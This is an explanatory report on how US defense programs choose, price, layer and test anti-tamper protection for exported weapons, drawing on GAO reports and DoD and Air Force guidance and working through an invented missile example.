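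Changing the list also doesn't alter the protections built into missiles the ally already has in storage. It mainly affects what the program must do for repairs, upgrades and later sales. If an upgrade in year 8 gives the missiles a better algorithm, the program must put that algorithm through identification from the beginning, including a separate estimate of how long it will stay ahead.

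## Setting the level of protection and estimating its cost

After a program lists its critical technology, it must decide how strongly to protect each item. Anyone with a good laboratory can uncover a poorly protected secret, but excessive protection takes money and time away from the weapon itself.

### Consequence, exposure and threat

The Defense Acquisition University teaches program staff to judge each item by three factors.

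The consequence of compromise is the military advantage the United States would lose if an adversary exploited the technology, plus the time and resources needed to regain it. A secret that engineers could replace only with a new missile should score higher than one they could replace with a software update, even if both matter equally in battle.

Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the finished weapon through export or loss in battle. It depends mainly on where and how forces use the weapon.

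Threat is a foreign adversary's interest in the technology and skill in extracting it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, assesses this threat. Programs should confirm the assessment with a counterintelligence report and review the threats every year.

The university's example combines these factors on a risk chart that plots likelihood against consequence. The likelihood score comes from exposure, although it can also come from threat. The resulting risk level for each item goes into the anti-tamper plan. In the same example, anti-tamper protection counters exposure, while measures such as personnel and physical security counter threat.

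Department of Defense (DoD) documents differ on which factors determine the level of protection. Directive 5200.47E bases protection on consequence and anticipated exposure and does not mention threat. Instruction 5200.39 (DoD, 2015) includes all three factors, and the department's guidebook (DoD, 2022) adds the system's known vulnerabilities.

The difference could matter for a weapon that many countries will own but that no capable adversary seems to want. A program following the directive would still protect it heavily, while one following the instruction could argue for less protection. The directive's approach makes more sense for exports because a missile's protection is largely fixed when it leaves the factory, but a foreign government's interest and skill can change many times over the next 25 years.

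The definitions of these factors are public, but the detailed scoring guidance is restricted. The university refers readers to AT Guidelines v2.1, which they have to request from the Executive Agent. The 2022 guidebook refers them to the AT Desk Reference Guide and the AT Technical Implementation Guide. An outsider therefore can't calculate what level of protection a particular weapon should have, or check whether two programs scored the same technology the same way.

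### Export as the default

AT Guidelines v2.1 tells programs to assume export-level exposure, the highest level, by default. A foreign buyer usually receives several working weapons, while an enemy may recover only a single damaged one.

The default probably also reflects how late export decisions can come. Two of the programs in GAO's 2004 report planned to add anti-tamper protection only if their systems were approved for export, and one of them might have needed five years to add it properly. In that case, its first foreign customer would have had to wait, or the United States would have had to accept weaker protection.

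### Delay as the thing being bought

In draft procedures, DoD (2002) said anti-tamper protection should make an attack so slow and expensive that the next generation of the technology would be in service by the time the attack succeeded. According to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*, a reference page based on the department's acquisition guidance, a program should record how long it intends its protection to delay an adversary.

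If a technology will stay valuable for *L* years after delivery, and an adversary obtains the weapon *a* years after delivery, the protection has to delay the adversary by at least *L* − *a* years. The algorithm in the invented missile should stay valuable for 10 years. If an adversary gets a missile on the day of delivery, the protection has to last all 10 years, but if the first loss comes four years after delivery, six years is enough. Assuming export-level exposure means planning for a loss soon after delivery.

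The adversary also needs time to use what it learns. If updating its jammers takes a year, the missile needs one less year of protection. Planners should be careful about relying on this delay, since a software change to a jammer might take only weeks.

Huber and Scott recommend estimating these timelines before choosing any protection. In their example, the market would overtake a custom chip in three to five years, so ten years of protection would be useless for at least half that time. They contrast this with encrypted software, which might take ten times as long to break if the encryption were stronger. That could be enough to outlast the weapon, provided the attacker can't find the key inside it.

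Huber and Scott also give the example of a program that is spending $50 million on research and development, for which anti-tamper measures would cost $10 million, or 20 percent of that amount. They doubt that the measures are worth the money if they provide only five years of protection. They find the same $10 million much more attractive for a program that has a larger budget and gets 10 years of protection.

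The first program pays $2 million for each year of delay and the second pays $1 million. The larger budget makes the $10 million easier to afford, but it doesn't make the protection more valuable. A cheap missile can carry a secret worth far more than the missile's development cost. The price per year can also be misleading if the delay outlasts the secret. If commercial chips surpass the protected chip in four years, 10 years of protection for $10 million costs $2.5 million per useful year.

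A better comparison is with the cost of losing the secret. Huber and Scott suggest estimating what it would cost to develop replacement technology or regain the advantage another way, and AcqNotes lists the time and cost of a redesign among the things a program should record. Huber and Scott also warn that a successful attack does not always destroy the weapon's capability, because its performance may depend on other things the attacker has not learned. They therefore treat the anti-tamper requirement as negotiable, to be balanced against cost, schedule and military usefulness like any other requirement.

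### What programs expected to pay

The most detailed public cost figures come from GAO's 2004 report, which does not name the programs. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Program | Cost of anti-tamper protection | Effect on schedule or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that included a receiver | Estimated $31 million, a 10 percent increase in total unit cost | One service might not be able to buy as many units as proposed |
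| Program without enough money in its budget | Estimated $56 million, a 10 percent budget increase | Manager was waiting for separate funding before starting |
| Program that modified an existing contract | $12.5 million for design, installation and testing, after a first estimate of $35 million; possibly $3,372 more per unit in later production | Contributed to a 6-month delay |
| Program protecting two critical technologies | Estimated $87 million, half of it for testing | Protection only if the system won export approval; might take 5 years |
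| International program | Contractor had not finished its estimate | 60-day delay so far |

Most of these numbers are forecasts. The $3,372 is a contractor's estimate for future production, and the government had not finished negotiating the price. The $12.5 million, however, is the value of an awarded contract change. The figures give a sense of scale, but five programs are too few for a reliable average.

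The cost fell from $35 million to $12.5 million because the program office rejected some of the techniques the contractor had suggested and bought a smaller package, so the drop does not mean that the contractor overestimated by that much. GAO did not report whether the rejected techniques were unnecessary or whether the program accepted more risk to save money.

Testing can account for half the cost of anti-tamper protection. The program with the $87 million estimate expected to spend about $43.5 million on testing multiple techniques for two technologies. A budget that covers only design and parts could be far too low.

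International programs may pay more because the American and foreign versions of a weapon can need different techniques. Officials on the international program in the table thought further delays and cost increases were likely.

Spending on anti-tamper protection leaves less money for other things the military wants. Officials on the receiver upgrade worried that the higher price might force the service buying the most receivers to buy fewer.

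### Why late protection costs more

Huber and Scott reported that adding anti-tamper protection after a design is frozen is "extremely expensive", even when the technique itself is not. Protective hardware needs space and power. Engineers can leave room for it while they are still laying out a circuit board, but adding it later may require a new board, repeated tests and changes to the production line.

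GAO's evidence also suggests that adding anti-tamper protection late raises costs and causes delays. Several of the programs with large cost increases or delays were already in development or past it when they first tried to apply anti-tamper techniques. GAO did not compare early and late versions of the same protection, so it could not measure how much cost or delay came from waiting.

In one program, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on other parts of the system. The coating caused malfunctions, which the program did not discover until just before production. The program had to get a temporary waiver to run an early development test without the coating, and it was still working on the problem with its contractor when GAO reported.

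A program can also be ready for an anti-tamper technique before the technique has been developed. One program needed advanced protection for miniaturized components. Researchers had expected to finish developing it in 2002, but by the time of GAO's report the estimate had slipped to 2006, and officials were not sure the protection would suit their system. The department let the program rely on American personnel and a locked room when the system was abroad. That arrangement would not work for a weapon handed over to a foreign buyer.

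In 2008 GAO warned that choosing too little protection early on might force a program to retrofit a stronger solution, which would cost more and could reduce the weapon's performance.

The department has moved anti-tamper planning earlier. In its 2002 draft guidance, it asked programs for a conceptual approach by Milestone B, the start of system development. *PPP Evaluation Criteria*, a later checklist for program protection plans, calls for an anti-tamper concept at Milestone A, one stage earlier. Programs then need an initial plan before the preliminary design review and a final one before the critical design review, when engineers present the detailed design.

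Programs assume export-level exposure by default partly because they plan protection early, but this means paying to protect some weapons that will never be exported. Suppose protection costs $25 million if designed in and $50 million if added later for an export sale. Considering exports alone, designing it in is cheaper on average if the chance of a sale is above 50 percent. If late protection costs five times as much as early protection, the threshold falls to 20 percent. These ratios are invented, since the department has not published real ones. The possibility of battlefield losses strengthens the case for early protection, because a program cannot add protection to a missile the enemy has already captured.

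### Conflicting intelligence about the threat

A program that includes threat in its calculation depends on intelligence agencies for information about what foreign engineers can do. GAO found in 2008 that this information was sometimes contradictory and slow to arrive.

The department's anti-tamper guidebook for program managers advised them to request several threat assessments. One program office did so and received assessments that contradicted one another, so its staff had to decide which to believe. An anti-tamper official told GAO that other programs had also received conflicting assessments, usually about how well particular foreign countries could reverse-engineer equipment. Estimates of delay depend most on this part of the assessment, because a protection that would take one country's laboratory 10 years to defeat might take a better laboratory only two.

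If the assessment understates the threat, the technology remains vulnerable, and if it overstates the threat, the program pays for more protection than it needs. The program office is likely to notice the extra cost right away, but it may never learn that a foreign laboratory has defeated the protection.

Programs could also ask a group within the Defense Intelligence Agency for an assessment. The group could not complete any for about six months in 2006, and afterward it lacked the resources to produce as many as before. It queued new requests and gave waiting programs older assessments if any existed. One program office said its assessment took six to nine months. A team that has to settle its design in the meantime must either guess or risk having to change it later.

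### How much is enough

Even with a reliable threat assessment, a manager still has to decide how much protection is needed. GAO spoke with five programs that had reached this point, and four had difficulty deciding. An official from one program said the protection developed for one of its critical technologies might not prevent reverse engineering. Another program office found it hard to choose between competing contractors because it did not know how to determine the level of protection it needed. A program office in that position may favor the lowest bid even if it offers too little protection.

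GAO attributed much of the problem to managers having no model for comparing the strength of different solutions and no tool for estimating their costs. This makes the calculation that Huber and Scott recommend very hard, because it requires both a price and a number of years.

Some program offices relied on other security rules instead. Officials in one office considered anti-tamper protection interchangeable with information assurance, the protection of information and computer systems. They believed meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of information assurance requirements should be enough. They did not know about the department's anti-tamper resources and had not consulted the team that checks anti-tamper solutions. Defense officials agreed that some measures overlap but said meeting one set of requirements does not guarantee adequate protection under the other.

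The department was drafting its classified guidelines at the time. Programs now have such guidelines, but outsiders can't judge whether the guidelines have made it easier to choose a level of protection.

### Pricing the invented missile

Suppose the protection for the hypothetical missile's jamming algorithm costs $25 million to develop, a made-up figure within the range GAO reported. Protecting each of the 1,000 missiles costs another $3,372, the contractor's estimate in the GAO report. That adds about $3.4 million, for a total of about $28.4 million.

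Development accounts for almost 90 percent of that total. Doubling the order to 2,000 missiles would raise the bill to only $31.7 million, so the protection costs much less per missile in a large fleet. The secret needs the same level of protection whatever the fleet's size, because one missile is enough to reveal it.

If the protection delays an adversary for 10 years, it costs the program about $2.8 million per protected year. If it lasts only five years, the cost doubles to about $5.7 million per protected year, and the adversary has the algorithm for the second half of its useful life.

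Whether either price is reasonable depends on what the advantage is worth. If officials value each year of it at $4 million, ten years are worth $40 million, which is more than the $28.4 million the protection costs. Five years are worth $20 million, which is $8.4 million less than the cost. The protection has to last about 7.1 years to break even.

Suppose a contractor offers a simpler package that costs $15 million in total and will reliably last five years. The table compares the two packages, counting only the years when the algorithm is still valuable and the adversary has a missile but not yet the algorithm.

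| Package and outcome | Protected years gained | Cost per year ($ million) | Value minus cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full package lasts 10 years | 10 | 2.8 | +11.6 |
| Full package lasts 5 years | 5 | 5.7 | −8.4 |
| Full package lasts 10 years, but the adversary gets its first missile in year 4 | 6 | 4.7 | −4.4 |
| Simpler package lasts 5 years | 5 | 3.0 | +5.0 |

The full package costs $13.4 million more and might add five years of protection, which would be worth $20 million. If the adversary gets a missile at delivery and the full package will last either five years or 10, the program should choose it only if the program is at least 67 percent confident that the package will last 10. That is high confidence for a prediction about an unknown laboratory, even if the program has tested the protection on real components. Better tools, including AI, could also shorten the delay after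 the missiles are delivered.

The date of the first loss also matters. If the adversary gets no missile until year 4, the simpler package keeps the algorithm secret until year 9, and the full package would add only one useful year for its extra $13.4 million. A program that assumes export-level exposure will still tend to buy the full package, which is reasonable if it cannot predict when the first missile will be lost.

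The answer is just as sensitive to the value of the secret. If each year of advantage is worth $10 million instead of $4 million, the five extra years are worth $50 million, and a 27 percent chance of getting them is enough to justify the full package. A program with a very valuable secret can therefore sensibly pay for protection that will probably fall short of its estimated delay. But the value of a year of advantage is at least as hard to estimate as the delay, and could rise sharply if the ally went to war.

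## Building the layers of protection

The Department of Defense does not disclose how it protects a particular weapon, but it has to tell companies what it wants to buy. In September 2022, the Executive Agent's program office invited bids for a contract worth up to $499 million over 10 years. *DOD Solicits Proposals for $499M Anti-Tamper Tech Development Contract* (Edwards, 2022) lists three product areas: secure processing, "volume protection and sensors", and cryptographic protection. Roughly, the office wanted chips that can run secret software safely, enclosures that detect an intruder, and encryption with secure key storage.

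A program can't install such products as they are. The Executive Agent told GAO in 2004 that contractors had produced several generic concepts, but that each program would have to develop them further before they worked on its own system. Huber and Scott still advise engineers to look for an existing technique before inventing one. A slightly modified encryption algorithm, for example, can provide a different kind of protection from the one its designers intended.

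Much more is public about civilian equipment, especially hardware security modules, which banks and other organizations use to store and use cryptographic keys. Their makers also plan for an attacker who has the device on a lab bench. However, most of these modules sit in air-conditioned rooms with a steady power supply, while a missile may spend years in a depot and then fly under an aircraft's wing. The department does not confirm whether its weapons use similar designs, so the civilian examples below show only how a technique can work.

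### Coatings and hard cases

An opaque coating, which is hard to remove without wrecking the chip, can protect both the circuit's layout and any data in the chip's memory. Huber and Scott describe thin coatings that resist etching, the use of chemicals to dissolve material.

A hard case protects a whole circuit board in a similar way. Both are passive barriers, which need no power, work as well in a depot as in flight, and cannot be triggered by accident.

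Coatings can trap heat or put stress on delicate parts, and GAO found two programs in which coatings had made systems malfunction. Coatings also make repairs harder, because a technician who cannot remove the coating safely has to replace the whole component.

The main weakness of a passive barrier is that it does not respond to an attack, so the secret stays inside the chip for as long as the attacker keeps working.

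Some enclosures only show that someone has opened them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how to protect AI chips, suggests that these tamper-evident enclosures could be simpler and faster to build than ones that respond to tampering, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They make sense if someone will inspect them later. American officials might check a seal on an ally's missile, but a seal does not protect the technology in a missile that an enemy has captured.

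### Enclosures that detect an intruder

Active protection uses sensors to detect tampering and a circuit to respond. Civilian devices use several kinds of sensor, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). A switch can detect an opened lid, and a light sensor can detect light entering a sealed box. A security mesh covers more of the surface, with fine conductors running through the walls of the enclosure and a circuit inside that measures their resistance. If someone cuts or drills through a conductor, the resistance changes and the circuit raises an alarm.

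The same paper proposes monitoring larger equipment through changes in how radio waves travel inside it. This could work for a cabinet too big or irregular to wrap in a mesh, but designers would have to keep the signal from disturbing the weapon's electronics.

An enclosure is useful because few designers can choose a well-protected version of every chip. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) explains that chips are slow and expensive to develop, so their built-in protection varies. An enclosure can protect both well-protected and poorly protected chips, along with the wiring between them.

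FIPS 140-3, the standard the U.S. and Canadian governments use for cryptographic equipment, shows how civilian protection progresses from passive barriers to active sensing. *Physical Security* (2024), a guide to the standard by the chipmaker AMD, describes four levels of physical protection, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the standard adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective layer |
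| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and opaque material that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing, with sensors on removable covers and doors and immediate erasure of unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

A device at level 3 or 4 also has to stay secure outside its normal operating range. At level 3 the maker can show this through testing, while level 4 requires built-in protection against conditions such as abnormal temperatures or voltages. These levels don't directly measure how long a foreign laboratory would need to open a missile.

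Level 4 devices are rare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and noted that neither company publishes much about how its protections work. The strongest designs are therefore partly secret even in the civilian market.

### Power in storage

A mesh can trigger an alarm only if the circuit that measures it has power. For decades, makers of secure enclosures have used batteries to power that circuit while the main system is off.

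Obermaier and Immler write that a battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, complicates shipping and rules out extended storage. They add that a circuit that has to run for years on a small battery cannot draw enough power for very sensitive measurements. But a powered circuit can erase a secret the moment it detects an intruder.

The missile in the running example has to last 25 years, mostly in storage. A program that chose battery-backed sensors would have to arrange battery changes in a foreign depot or accept that the protection would eventually stop working.

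One alternative is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in an object. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes civilian enclosures that use the mesh itself as that object. The differences give each mesh its own pattern of capacitance, the ability of neighboring conductors to hold electric charge.

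The device measures this pattern each time it starts and converts it into a key. It uses that key to decrypt its other keys, which it stores only in encrypted form. When the power is off, the first key exists only as the physical structure of the enclosure. If someone drills through the mesh, the pattern changes, the next measurement produces the wrong key, and the stored secrets remain unreadable.

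The device can therefore be stored without power, as *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out. It still needs faster protection while it is running, because the working keys are in its memory, and the paper's design includes sensors for this purpose.

However, heat, cold and other environmental changes also alter the measurement, so the device uses error correction to recover the right key despite small changes. If it corrects too little, a missile might not start on a cold morning, but if it corrects too much, it might also tolerate a small hole, a tradeoff that *The Wiretap Channel* calls a "dilemma".

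Obermaier and Immler argue that researchers should put more effort into PUF enclosures than into battery-backed ones. They have helped develop PUF enclosures themselves, and they base their argument on civilian research, but it is still a strong argument when applied to a weapon that spends most of its life switched off. The U.S. Navy also sought reliable PUFs in 2011 as part of a research program on protecting electronics, according to Interference Technology's *Navy Seeks Anti-Tamper Technologies for Electronics Systems*.

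### Encryption and the stored key

Encryption scrambles software and data so that an attacker who copies the missile's memory can't read them without the key. It adds almost no weight, but the processor needs time to decrypt the software, and the program office has to create, load and track keys for as long as the weapon is in service.

If the cipher has no flaw, the attacker can only try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 56-bit key should take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The 1997 estimates that Huber and Scott reproduce closely match this rule. They give 2 seconds for a 40-bit key, which implies about 36 hours for a 56-bit key, and their figure is 35 hours.

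Searching for a 112-bit key would take an estimated 10¹⁴ years, and searching for a 128-bit key would take 10¹⁹ years. A computer a million times faster than the one assumed in these estimates would cut the search for an 80-bit key from 70,000 years to about 26 days, but would still need 10¹³ years for a 128-bit key. Modern ciphers commonly use keys of 128 bits or more, so longer keys would not improve the missile's protection against this kind of search.

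A missile has to decrypt its own software, so it must carry the key, and a longer key doesn't help if an attacker can find it there. Where engineers keep the key therefore matters more than its length. Civilian devices offer three main options for storing it.

| Where the key comes from | Power needed in storage | Effect of tampering | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed memory | Yes | A circuit can erase the key at once | The device also loses the key if the battery fails |
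| Permanent memory inside a chip | No | A circuit can respond only while it has power | The key remains in the chip when the power is off |
| A PUF | No | Damage changes the key | Temperature and wear can also affect the key |

AMD offers the first option on one of its commercial chips. A block of circuitry monitors the port engineers use for testing and debugging, and it can erase a key in battery-backed memory if it detects tampering. It also accepts signals from other sensors in the equipment. AMD leaves the coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished product, so the chip provides only part of the protection.

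Engineers also have to protect the software after the missile decrypts it. One approach is to decrypt it only inside a secure processor, so that readable software never travels along the wires between chips. This limits the available memory and the choice of processor, so engineers may have to use a slower or more expensive chip.

The Executive Agent's office has tried to reduce that penalty. Around 2016 it asked industry for ways to secure commercial microcontrollers and configurable chips (FPGAs), according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force surveys industry for trusted computing, anti-tamper enabling technologies*.

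A program must also decide whether to give every missile the same key. Using a different key for each missile complicates production and maintenance, and does little to protect the algorithm already in the missiles, because all 1,000 contain the same one. Separate keys become more useful if the program sends out a better algorithm in year 8. An opponent who had opened one early missile could decrypt any copy of the upgrade they intercepted if the missiles shared a key, but only the copy meant for that missile if they did not. Separate keys would also let the program exclude a missing missile from the upgrade.

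### Checking and disguising the software

Encryption keeps an attacker from reading software but does not always keep them from replacing it. Authenticated start-up guards against replacement. When the system switches on, a small program in permanent memory checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software then checks the piece after it, and so on until the whole system is running.

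The manufacturer signs each piece of software with a private key that never leaves the manufacturer's premises. The missile needs only the matching public key to check the signatures. An attacker who reads the public key still cannot forge a signature, so engineers have to prevent anyone from changing it but do not have to keep it secret.

Authenticated start-up mainly protects against alteration, such as an owner installing software that removes an export restriction. It does not prevent anyone from reading the algorithm, so the program still needs encryption. Authentication also slows start-up and makes maintenance depend on the signing system. If the manufacturer loses its private key in year 15, it may be unable to fix a software fault in missiles that will be in service for another 10 years.

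Hardware can also use a key to show that it is genuine. IBM (2021) ships its 4769 hardware security module with a device key that signs test messages to confirm that the module is authentic and has not been tampered with. A weapon could use a similar check to reject altered replacement parts.

Obfuscation makes software harder to understand even when an attacker can read it. A tool rewrites the program to do the same job in a more confusing way, perhaps by scattering related instructions or adding misleading ones. *Anti-Tamper Technology* (Cain, 2013) lists obfuscation as one of four kinds of software protection, along with encryption wrappers, hardware-assisted protection, and watermarking and fingerprinting. This master's project draws on public sources, so it shows what people in the field discuss but does not establish what any weapon contains.

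An encryption wrapper keeps a program encrypted and decrypts parts of it as needed. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help investigators trace a leaked copy to its source, but it does not slow an attacker.

Obfuscation can still delay an analyst somewhat after encryption has failed. But obfuscated software is usually larger and slower, which is a serious problem for a missile that has to process signals within milliseconds. It is also harder for the program's own engineers to test and repair. The delay is especially hard to estimate because an analyst may need to understand only the part of the software that rejects jamming.

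Obfuscation might also hide restrictions from a weapon's owner. Cain quotes a 2010 article on hidden code that could stop exported U.S. technology from working after a hostile government took power. In the article, Tim Teitelbaum, the chief executive of the software company GrammaTech, said U.S. officials did not want anyone to deactivate the code. Teitelbaum was a contractor speaking to the press, and the department has not identified any exported weapon that contains such code.

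### Responding to a detected intrusion

When a sensor detects tampering, the system can erase its keys, which engineers call zeroization. Erasing a short key takes much less time than erasing all the software, and has nearly the same effect if the software is encrypted. The attacker still has the hardware and can study its circuits, so zeroization does little to protect secrets in a chip's design.

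Self-destructing components can also protect the hardware. Huber and Scott describe components that damage themselves beyond reconstruction after use or in certain environments. Self-destruction is the most expensive response to trigger by mistake, because the owner has to replace the component. An explosive mechanism is also a safety risk for everyone who stores, carries or repairs the weapon.

Even erasure can permanently disable IBM's card. Two coin-sized batteries power the memory that holds the device key. According to the manual, if any sensor is triggered "by tampering or accident", the card erases the key and never works again. Removing battery power has the same effect.

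IBM tells customers to store the card between 1°C and 60°C and to ship it in its original packaging with gel packs that steady the temperature. The lower limit during shipping is −34°C. A missile carried under an aircraft's wing can be exposed to colder air, so a weapon's sensors have to tolerate a wider temperature range than the card does.

Suppose that sensors in the invented missile trigger falsely at a made-up rate of once every 1,000 missile-years. Over the fleet's 25,000 missile-years, the ally should expect to lose about 25 missiles to false alarms, about 15 of them after year 10, when the algorithm is no longer worth protecting. A program could avoid those 15 losses if it had a safe way to turn off the destructive response at year 10.

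Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree before the missile erases anything, but an attacker can then prevent erasure by disabling either one. If either sensor can trigger erasure on its own, the attacker has to disable both, though the fleet will have more false alarms.

Graded responses offer a better compromise. Some civilian chips from STMicroelectronics respond to potential tampering by locking some of their secrets until software takes a further step. If tampering is confirmed, the chips erase those secrets.

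Silicon Labs' *Tamper Responses* describes a finer scale of responses on another family of civilian chips. The designer chooses how the chip responds to each kind of tamper signal. It can ignore the signal, alert the main processor, add the signal to a count, restart, or permanently erase its configuration. Once the configuration is erased, the chip no longer starts, and no one, including the manufacturer, can recover its secrets.

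The count is meant to filter out isolated false signals. In Silicon Labs' example, the chip takes stronger action only after 32 events in about one second. Designers can set the threshold from 2 to 256 events and the period from 32 milliseconds to more than two years. All the sensors that use the filter share one count, so unrelated disturbances could add up over a long period. If the period is too short, the filter could miss a slow series of related events. The company recommends permanent erasure only when the device appears to be under attack, for example after several voltage disturbances in quick succession.

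The missile's protection system might only log a single unusual temperature reading. If someone opened the lid, it might lock the key until an authorized depot unlocked it, and if someone cut the mesh, it might erase the key. This would spare many missiles that a simpler system would disable, but the unlocking procedure would need protection because an attacker could try to use it. Milder responses also give attackers more chances to learn how the sensors behave.

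The Navy's 2011 research program sought long-lasting layers that would detect tampering without revealing that they had done so. Its goals also included memory erasure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Advanced anti-tamper technologies are goal of Navy Protection of Electronics Systems solicitation* (2011) reports that the program was meant to stop potentially hostile countries from reverse-engineering military technology. An attacker who gets no signal cannot easily tell which action caused the erasure. But an honest technician might not realize what had happened either, and could return a disabled weapon to service unless the depot had its own way to check.

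In a research request, the Army sought ways to track attempts to tamper with uncrewed weapons and to deactivate battery-operated ones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army researchers shop industry for technologies in miniature electronics, sensors, and anti-tamper*. Deactivation can keep an enemy from using a captured weapon, but it does not by itself keep the enemy from taking it apart.

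### Letting a technician in

Repair is difficult because technicians, like attackers, often start by opening the case, connecting test equipment and disturbing the power supply. The more reliably an enclosure responds to these actions, the more the repair crew needs an approved way to bypass the response.

Even changing the batteries on IBM's card takes care, because any loss of power during the procedure erases the key. The technician has to connect a separate power source through a USB cable, confirm that a green light is on, replace both batteries the right way round, and only then disconnect the cable. That may be acceptable for a card in a data center, but an armed force might have to repeat a similar procedure on 1,000 missiles.

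One solution is to give depots a code or a tool that suspends the tamper response. The United States then has to protect that code or tool, and an ally that can repair its own missiles also has the means to open them. Another solution is to let depots replace the whole protected module without opening it. This is safer, but the ally needs spare modules and has to send faulty ones back to a facility the United States trusts. Some missiles may be out of service in the meantime.

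A third option is to let technicians diagnose faults and load software through an external port, so that they rarely need to open the case. This keeps maintenance quick and avoids false alarms, but the port also gives attackers another way into the system.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose the program protects its missile with three layers. In this invented example, a capable laboratory needs 3 months to get through the enclosure, 6 months to get past the coating on the processor, and 18 months to defeat the protection around the key. If the laboratory must finish each task before starting the next, the total delay is 3 + 6 + 18 = 27 months.

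The missile also has a maintenance port, and the same laboratory would need only 4 months to obtain the algorithm through it. An attacker can choose the quicker path, so the missile's real delay is 4 months. Huber and Scott illustrate this with an old adage that a special lock on the front door will not protect the back gate. To find a system's delay, engineers add the delays along each path and take the smallest total.

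The algorithm should stay valuable for 10 years, so even 27 months of protection is far too short if an opponent gets a missile on the day of delivery. Still, the program will gain nothing from stronger layers until it fixes the port.

| Design | Path through the layers (months) | Path through the port (months) | Real delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| Key protection doubled to 36 months | 45 | 4 | 4 |
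| Port strengthened to 15 months | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Port strengthened to 40 months | 27 | 40 | 27 |
| Port removed | 27 | None | 27 |

If each year of advantage is worth $4 million, as assumed earlier, the original design's 4 months are worth about $1.3 million. Strengthening the port to 15 months adds 11 months, worth about $3.7 million. Doubling the key protection adds no value, even though it lengthens the longest delay in the design.

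The 27-month total is optimistic, because delays add up only when an attacker has to work through the layers in order. If the processor is a commercial product, a laboratory can buy copies and study the coating and the key protection while another team works on the enclosure. If all three tasks run at once, the delay could fall to about 18 months, the length of the slowest task. A custom chip makes this preparation harder, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

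One weakness can also defeat several layers. Suppose a flaw in the start-up software lets an attacker read the algorithm after the missile has decrypted it. The attacker would no longer need to remove the coating or extract the key. If finding and using the flaw takes 5 months after the enclosure is open, the whole attack takes 3 + 5 = 8 months, and the bypassed layers add none of their 24 months of delay.

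Layers are less likely to fail together if they do not depend on the same component. A battery that powers both the enclosure's sensors and the circuit that erases the key is a shared weakness, unless losing power also destroys the key. IBM's card destroys its key when it loses power, which is safer against an intruder but means that a dead battery permanently disables the card. A program could combine a powered mesh with a PUF so that one protection still works if the battery fails, but this adds parts and possible causes of false alarms.

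Uncertainty makes additional paths more dangerous than their average delays suggest. If a missile has two possible paths, each equally likely to take 12 months or 36 months, each path takes 24 months on average. But if an attacker works on both at once, and the two delays are independent, the secret lasts 36 months only if both paths are slow, which has a 25 percent chance. The expected delay is 0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 12 = 18 months. With four such paths, it falls to 13.5 months.

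A program can gain more protection by removing a connector or a test mode than by adding another layer. Maintenance crews may object, because a missile without that connector is slower and more expensive to repair. Engineers also have to know that an attack path exists before they can remove it or estimate how long it would delay an attacker.

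## Testing whether the protection holds

Designers can remove only the attack paths they know about. Testing is supposed to find the others, and it can account for half of a program's anti-tamper spending. Testers have to determine both whether the contractor built the protection described in the plan and how long that protection would withstand attack in a good foreign laboratory.

A weapon can pass every test based on its protection plan and still be vulnerable. The plan for the invented missile describes an enclosure, a coating and protection around the key. Inspectors confirm that the enclosure raises an alarm when someone cuts it, that the coating covers the processor, and that the circuit erases the key in time. But a capable laboratory can still extract the algorithm through the maintenance port in four months, because nobody included the port in the plan or wrote a test for it.

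### The four evaluation points

The U.S. Air Force's *Program Protection Planning for Life Cycle Management* (2013) has the most detailed public schedule for checking anti-tamper work. Its four "evaluation points" follow the milestones and design reviews of a normal weapons program.

| Evaluation point | When | What the program submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milestone A, early in the program | A concept, with a technical approach and a first cost estimate |
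| 2 | Milestone B and the preliminary design review | A plan, with an updated list of the critical technology on the weapon and the protections for it |
| 3 | Critical design review | A detailed plan, with the procedures for testing the protection |
| 4 | Milestone C, before production | A report that goes through the completed tests step by step |

Programs were to submit their plans at least 60 days before the milestone. The largest programs needed at least 90 days, because an under secretary's office also had to review their protection plans. The Air Force considered 120 days ideal.

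The Air Force's anti-tamper lead, an office at its headquarters, reviewed the plans and checked that similar technology had similar protection elsewhere. It could approve plans for direct commercial sales. For foreign military sales and weapons meant only for U.S. forces, it commented on the plan and sent a recommendation to the milestone decision authority, which made the final decision.

At the first three points, reviewers mostly look at documents. An experienced reviewer may still notice an unprotected port on a drawing, while it is cheap to remove. Asking for the test procedures at the critical design review also makes it harder for a program to tailor the tests to what the finished hardware can pass.

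Only the fourth point depends on results from hardware, and it comes just before production. If the tests reveal a serious weakness, 60 days is unlikely to be enough to redesign a circuit board and retest it. The program then has to choose between delaying the missile and producing it with a known weakness.

The anti-tamper lead also gave programs assessment reports on commercial and government products that could protect critical technology. A program that uses an assessed product can avoid repeating some of the assessment, but it still has to test the product in its own system because a sensor that works well in one enclosure might miss an intrusion in another.

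### What has changed since 2013

The Air Force replaced the pamphlet in March 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) requires programs to send their anti-tamper plans to the service's anti-tamper office before Milestones A, B and C. The requirement covers domestic programs and both kinds of foreign sale. The sentence setting it does not mention the critical design review or a minimum number of days.

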